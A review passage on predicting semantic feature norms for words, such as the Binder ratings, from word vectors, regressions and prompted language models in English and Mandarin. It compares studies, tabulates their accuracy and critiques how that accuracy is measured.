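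### What human ratings would add

People's judgments could show which features should change when a noun moves between subject and object position and which should not. Kako's participants gave subjects and objects similar ratings on properties unrelated to grammar, such as being liquid. If a mapping changed *Taste* or *Temperature* as much as *Biomotion* after such a move, its predictions would reflect a general disturbance rather than a construal of the noun.

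Constructions also don't affect all agent and patient properties equally. Suozzi, Lebani and Maggiolini (2025), in *What Makes an Agent an Agent?*, asked 93 people to rate five such properties in 39 pairs of Italian sentences, in which an instrument was either the subject or part of a prepositional phrase. Some ratings depended on the grammar, and others on the word and on what people know about the world. A mapping that raised every agent property of every subject would get the ratings that depend on the word and world knowledge wrong.

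Kolling and colleagues' results suggest how many ratings such a check would need for English constructions. When people rated words in sentences, the reliability of a single participant's ratings was only about 0.25, but the average of eight participants had a reliability above 0.7. The average rating was 2.67 in the sentences meant to weaken a feature and 4.23 in those meant to strengthen it. Constructions probably have smaller effects, so the ratings would have to be more precise.

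A first test could still be fairly small. Eight people rating 15 names in both constructions on the seven features from the *London* study would produce 1,680 ratings, compared with nearly 12,000 in Kolling and colleagues' study. Researchers could then compare the predicted and human changes for each name and feature. They should include names such as *Alice*, which clearly refer to people in both constructions. If the predicted rating for *Landmark* fell as much for *Alice* as for *London*, the mapping would be responding to the missing *to*.

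## Predicting norms for new words and languages

A psychologist who needs Binder ratings for a word outside the original 535 can pay about 30 people to provide them, predict them from the word's vector, or ask a chatbot. Researchers used vectors before chatbots, and early studies tried the method on vocabularies far too large to pay people to rate.

### Words that nobody has rated

Turton, Vinson and Smith (2020), in *Extrapolating Binder Style Word Embeddings to New Words*, trained a neural network on the Binder norms and used it to predict all 65 features for the 39,707 words of the Lancaster norms. The best-performing word vectors, Numberbatch, combine word2vec and GloVe with a human-compiled network of facts. On held-out Binder words, the average R² was 0.65 with Numberbatch and 0.61 with GloVe alone.

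The new words had no Binder ratings to test against, so Turton and colleagues checked the predictions indirectly. For each feature, they calculated its correlations with all the other features, once in the human ratings and once in the predictions for new words. The two lists of correlations had an average cosine similarity of 0.985. But this check can't detect wrong predictions for particular words, because swapping the full sets of predicted ratings between words, such as *banana* and *justice*, would leave every correlation between features unchanged.

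A better check used the Lancaster ratings, which people did provide for the new words. The eleven Lancaster scales correlated with the predicted Binder features in much the same pattern as with the human-rated ones (an average cosine of 0.94). But cosine ignores overall size, so it would be just as high if every correlation were half as large. The correlation between predicted *Taste* and people's taste ratings would measure accuracy more directly, but the paper shows it only as a shade in a chart.

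### One sentence about an unknown word

A good vector usually requires hundreds of occurrences of a word. Yet people who read "We found a cute, hairy wampimuk sleeping behind the tree" guess at once that a wampimuk is an animal. Wang, Roller and Erk (2017), in *Distributional Modeling on a Diet*, tried to predict McRae features from a single occurrence in the same way. Their model learns 50 topics from known words, and each topic links grammatical contexts to features. One topic might link being the object of *cook* or *eat* to *is edible*. For a word seen once, in context w, the probability of feature q is

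P(q | w) = Σ_z P(z | w) P(q | z)

where the sum is over the topics z. Averaged over all single occurrences, the MAP was 0.21, not much better than the 0.16 from ranking features by how common they are. The 20 best contexts for each word averaged 0.47, more than the 0.36 the model reached from all of a word's occurrences together. For *gown*, being the object of *undo* was enough to predict that it is clothing, is long and has sleeves. However, finding the best contexts required knowing the answers. When Wang and colleagues instead picked contexts whose known words resemble one another, the score was 0.35.

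### Binder norms in Chinese

Most languages have far fewer norms than English. Qiu, Hsu and Chersoni (2023) translated the 535 Binder words and the survey questions into Mandarin and collected 15 sets of ratings per word online (*Collecting and Predicting Neurocognitive Norms for Mandarin Chinese*). They replaced *banjo* with *erhu*, a Chinese string instrument, and added a suffix to mark ambiguous words as adjectives. Their norms have 68 features because they separate pairs such as *Hot* and *Cold*, which the published English norms merge.

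Qiu and colleagues then predicted the ratings from static vectors, leaving out one word at a time. They correlated the predictions with the actual ratings, both across all the features of one word (the word score) and across all the words on one feature (the feature score).

| Vectors | Regression | Word score | Feature score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, web text | ridge | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| skip-gram, Wikipedia | ridge | 0.66 | 0.44 |
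| random numbers | random forest | 0.51 | −0.02 |

Random vectors contain no information about the words, but they still reached a word score of 0.51 because the regression can learn the average profile. That profile could account for much of the English word score of 0.74 that Herasimchyk and colleagues report, so the feature score is a better measure of what the vectors add.

### Regression against prompting

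In *Multilingual prediction of semantic norms with language models*, Peng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) expanded the Chinese norms to at least 30 ratings per word and compared regression with prompting in both languages. They used the 59 features rated for every word in both sets.

For the regressions, they averaged each word's last-layer vectors over up to 500 Wikipedia sentences and fitted a ridge regression with five-fold cross-validation. They also trained static fastText vectors on Wikipedia. For prompting, they gave a chatbot the word and the survey question for one feature, with one example of a high rating and one of a medium rating. The correlations below are feature scores:

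| Method | English, correlation | English, squared error | Chinese, correlation | Chinese, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, random vectors | −0.01 | 2.17 | −0.02 | 0.73 |
| Regression, fastText | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Regression, GPT-2 | 0.59 | 1.16 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Regression, BERT for one language | 0.62 | 1.05 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Regression, multilingual BERT | 0.55 | 1.37 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
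| Prompting, GPT-4o | 0.69 | 1.06 | 0.47 | 2.14 |
| Prompting, Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.50 | 2.38 | 0.41 | 1.45 |
| Prompting, Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.38 | 3.93 | 0.24 | 3.68 |

GPT-4o has the highest correlation in both languages. Regression from BERT has the lowest squared error, slightly lower than the others in English and much lower in Chinese. Peng and colleagues' conclusion that regression is generally more accurate holds against the two small open models, but GPT-4o ranks the words better than any of the regressions.

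In Chinese, random vectors gave a squared error of 0.73. The Chinese BERT did no better by this measure, and multilingual BERT reduced the error by only 11 percent. The average ratings must vary little between words, which makes it hard to improve on a prediction near the average. A regression learns this narrow range from its training ratings. GPT-4o had no such training, and its error was almost three times that of random vectors. Rescaling its answers with some human ratings would probably remove much of this error without changing how it ranks the words.

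### From one language to the other

If words and their translations have similar vectors, a regression fitted in one language could predict norms for a language that has none. Peng and colleagues tested this with multilingual BERT, which was trained on text in many languages. They fitted the regression to English vectors and ratings and applied it to Chinese vectors, then did the reverse. The feature scores were 0.36 from English to Chinese and 0.35 from Chinese to English. Static fastText vectors, aligned with a bilingual dictionary, did about as well (0.34 and 0.37). A multilingual version of GPT did worse from Chinese to English (0.19).

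A much simpler method is to look up a Chinese word's English translation and copy its human ratings. This scores 0.60, the average correlation between the English and Chinese human ratings across features. That is higher than every Chinese result in the table, including those of regressions trained on Chinese ratings.

The test words were translations of the training words, and Peng and colleagues don't describe holding any of them out. If the vectors had been perfectly aligned, the regression could have scored about 0.60 too by reproducing the English ratings. The 0.36 therefore measures mainly how well the model aligns the two languages. It doesn't show how well the method would work for a word without ratings in either language, which is when someone would need it.

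Agreement between the two groups of people also varies a lot by feature. It is above 0.75 for *Shape*, *Color*, *Pattern*, *Social* and *Pleasant*, and close to zero for *Away* and *Surprised*. Multilingual BERT fails on the same two features, as expected, because it learned from one group's ratings and was tested on the other's. Peng and colleagues connect the low agreement on space and time to differences in how English and Mandarin speakers talk about them. Agreement would also be low if the two groups understood a translated question differently, so this explanation needs a separate test.

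### Asking a model to list features

Unlike a regression, which can only predict features already in the norms, a prompted model can also produce new ones. Hansen and Hebart (2022), in *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, prompted GPT-3 to generate norms for 1,854 objects. They gave it three example questions, such as "What are the properties of a chair?", with answers from the McRae norms, and then asked about a new object. They repeated this 30 times with different examples, so the number of runs that produced a feature could serve as its production frequency.

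GPT-3 generated 102 features per object, or 67 after the researchers removed the rarest ones, compared with 13 in the McRae norms and 36 in the CSLB norms. For 317 objects found in all three sets, similarities computed from the GPT-3 features correlated at 0.62 with human similarity judgments, compared with 0.63 for CSLB and 0.56 for McRae.

This is good evidence that the lists are useful for measuring similarity, but it doesn't show that people would list the same individual features, or even that those features are true. Hansen and Hebart report no obvious errors among the most frequent features, but they didn't ask people to check the lists. They also warn that GPT-3 may have copied the style of its human examples, which came from McRae's norms, and its mix of feature types did resemble McRae's more than CSLB's.

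*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used no examples. The researchers gave GPT-3 the prompt "List the features of a [concept]" five times for each of 30 concepts, which produced 580 different features. They then used GPT to decide whether each concept has each of these features.

Suresh and colleagues took the features from people and used models only to fill in the gaps. Their prompt gave one true and one false example and asked for a one-word answer, true or false. On the triplets they had selected, the completed norms agreed with people 86 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for fastText vectors, so the model's answers added information that ordinary word vectors lack.

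How many of the added features are wrong is harder to say. The researchers measured accuracy by d′, which is

d′ = z(share of true pairs accepted) − z(share of false pairs accepted)

where z converts a share into standard deviations. They report a d′ above 3, which sounds excellent. But a judge that accepts 93 percent of the true pairs and 7 percent of the false ones has a d′ of about 3, and 7 percent of 6.4 million pairs would be more than 500 false features per word. A stricter judge that accepts 75 percent of the true pairs and 1 percent of the false ones has the same d′ and would add only about 80. Without the two shares, d′ can't tell us how many of the roughly 700 features per word are false.

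### Asking several models for ratings

Asking for ratings is simpler because each answer is a single number, and it is practical for very large vocabularies. The study in *Machine individuality* (2026) asked every model it compared to rate the 107,083 words in 14 published sets of word norms.

Kolling and colleagues developed SCRIBE, a method for rating words on Binder's features in any sentence. It prompts four open models (Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) to rate from 0 to 6 how strongly a word is associated with a feature, then averages their ratings. For the 535 Binder words, presented without a sentence, the correlation with human ratings was between 0.61 and 0.74 for the single models and 0.77 for the average. The correlations are calculated across the features of each word, so part of the 0.77 comes from the average profile of all words.

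The prompt made a large difference. Replacing the definition of a feature with its name alone lowered the correlation of the averaged ratings from 0.77 to 0.60. Without the opening sentence, which describes the model as an expert in such ratings, the correlation was 0.70. Rewording the question or changing the scale had little effect. Differences in prompts may also explain why Qwen2.5 7B got a word score of 0.69 here but only 0.55 in English in Peng and colleagues' study, although the two studies also used slightly different features and types of correlation. A low score for a prompted model may therefore be due more to the prompt than to the model.

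Kolling and colleagues compared the averaged ratings for words in sentences with those of their 921 participants. The ceiling is the highest correlation possible given the noise in the human ratings.

| Word shown | People's mean | Models' mean | Correlation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in a sentence that weakens the feature | 2.67 | 1.58 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| alone | 3.23 | 2.18 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
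| in a sentence that strengthens the feature | 4.23 | 3.54 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

SCRIBE reaches 75 to 81 percent of the ceiling, making it about as accurate as the average rating from three to five people. Binder's published ratings of the same words without a sentence reach 84 percent, so SCRIBE comes close to the agreement between two groups of people.

The models' ratings are about a point too low, and they change more with the sentence than people's ratings do. From the weakening to the strengthening sentence, the mean rises by 1.96 points for the models and 1.56 for people. One reason may be that Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four raters, also wrote the sentences. The correlations don't measure how well SCRIBE predicts the effect of a sentence, because each one compares different words and features within a single condition. Correlating the models' change in rating with people's across word-feature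 pairs would measure this.

Kolling and colleagues also tested whether SCRIBE ratings help to predict brain activity. Using brain scans of seven people listening to autobiographical stories, they fitted a regression from the ratings to brain activity on nine stories and tested it on a tenth. Ratings that took the preceding words into account predicted the activity better than ratings of the words alone, both across the whole brain and in language regions. SCRIBE did about as well overall as QAEmb, a method based on a model's answers to 35 yes-or-no questions, and better in the angular gyrus, a region involved in combining meanings. Vectors taken directly from Llama 2 predicted brain activity better than SCRIBE, but SCRIBE has the advantage of rating named features, so researchers can see which features matter in which region.

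### Whether the models have seen the answers

The Binder ratings have been public since 2016, so a language model's training data may include them. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that models have memorised parts of popular personality and values questionnaires, and that larger models in the same family tend to memorise more. Word norms are long tables of numbers, so they are probably harder to memorise than a 44-item questionnaire, but models may still have memorised some of them.

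Peng and colleagues consider contamination very unlikely for their Chinese results because, by their account, the first Chinese norms appeared after GPT-4o's training data ends. GPT-4o could still have drawn on the English norms, since a model that had memorised them could translate the word and repeat its English ratings. It apparently didn't do this consistently, because its Chinese score was 0.47 and would otherwise have been nearer 0.60. From English to Chinese, GPT-4o's correlation falls by 32 percent and that of the best regression by 30 percent. This similarity suggests that memorised ratings didn't greatly raise GPT-4o's English score, since its correlation should otherwise have fallen further than the regression's.

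Researchers usually collect new human ratings to rule out that a model is repeating published ones, but this works only if the new ratings cover items that haven't been rated before. Kolling and colleagues collected ratings for some word-feature pairs that already have published Binder ratings, and a model that repeated those would reach 84 percent of the ceiling. Their ratings of words in sentences are a much safer test.

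### When predicted norms can replace human ones

A prompted rating shows what a language model outputs for a particular wording of the prompt. A poor rating doesn't mean that the model lacks the information, as Wu and colleagues' experiments with sensory ratings showed. A regression instead shows what a simple function can extract from the model's vectors. But the function learns the scale, the average profile and the links between features from hundreds of human ratings, so its predictions don't come from the language model alone.

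For someone who only wants the ratings, accuracy matters more than the source. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, advise against publishing model-generated norms without comparing them with human ratings, preferably for a few thousand words. They judge the model against the correlation between ratings from two groups of people. If a model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other, replacing one person's rating with the model's would hardly change the average. They recommend querying the model separately for each word, because earlier answers in a conversation influence later ones.

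The human ratings must be reliable too. If the average of 12 raters has a reliability of r, reaching 0.8 takes this many times as many raters:

n = 0.8 (1 − r) / (0.2 r)

With r = 0.6, that is 2.67 times as many, or 32 people. (Conde and colleagues use the same formula for this example but arrive at 19, which would leave the reliability at about 0.7.)

Training the model further on some of the human ratings can improve its predictions. In Conde and colleagues' test with ratings of how familiar English words are, this raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.8 to 0.9. The model is then fitted to human ratings, as a regression is, so the test words have to be different from the training words.

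Conde and colleagues recommend that researchers use a model's ratings only to supplement human ones, and not for words that have no human ratings. Yet the last step of their procedure is to estimate ratings for such words. Following their recommendation would make predicted norms almost pointless, since people need them for the words without ratings. A more workable rule is to test the method on a random sample of the new words, separately for each feature, and to use only the features that pass. In English, *Shape* might pass this test and *Away* might fail it.

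Whether predicted ratings are accurate enough also depends on their purpose. A psychologist choosing 40 words for things with a strong taste and 40 for things without one can tolerate errors of half a point, and can have people check the 80 words afterwards. Predicted ratings are a poor basis for claims about single words or about how people differ, because a regression or a model's average answer smooths out those differences. They also can't be used as evidence in debates about what models learn from text, since two language models may make the same mistakes.
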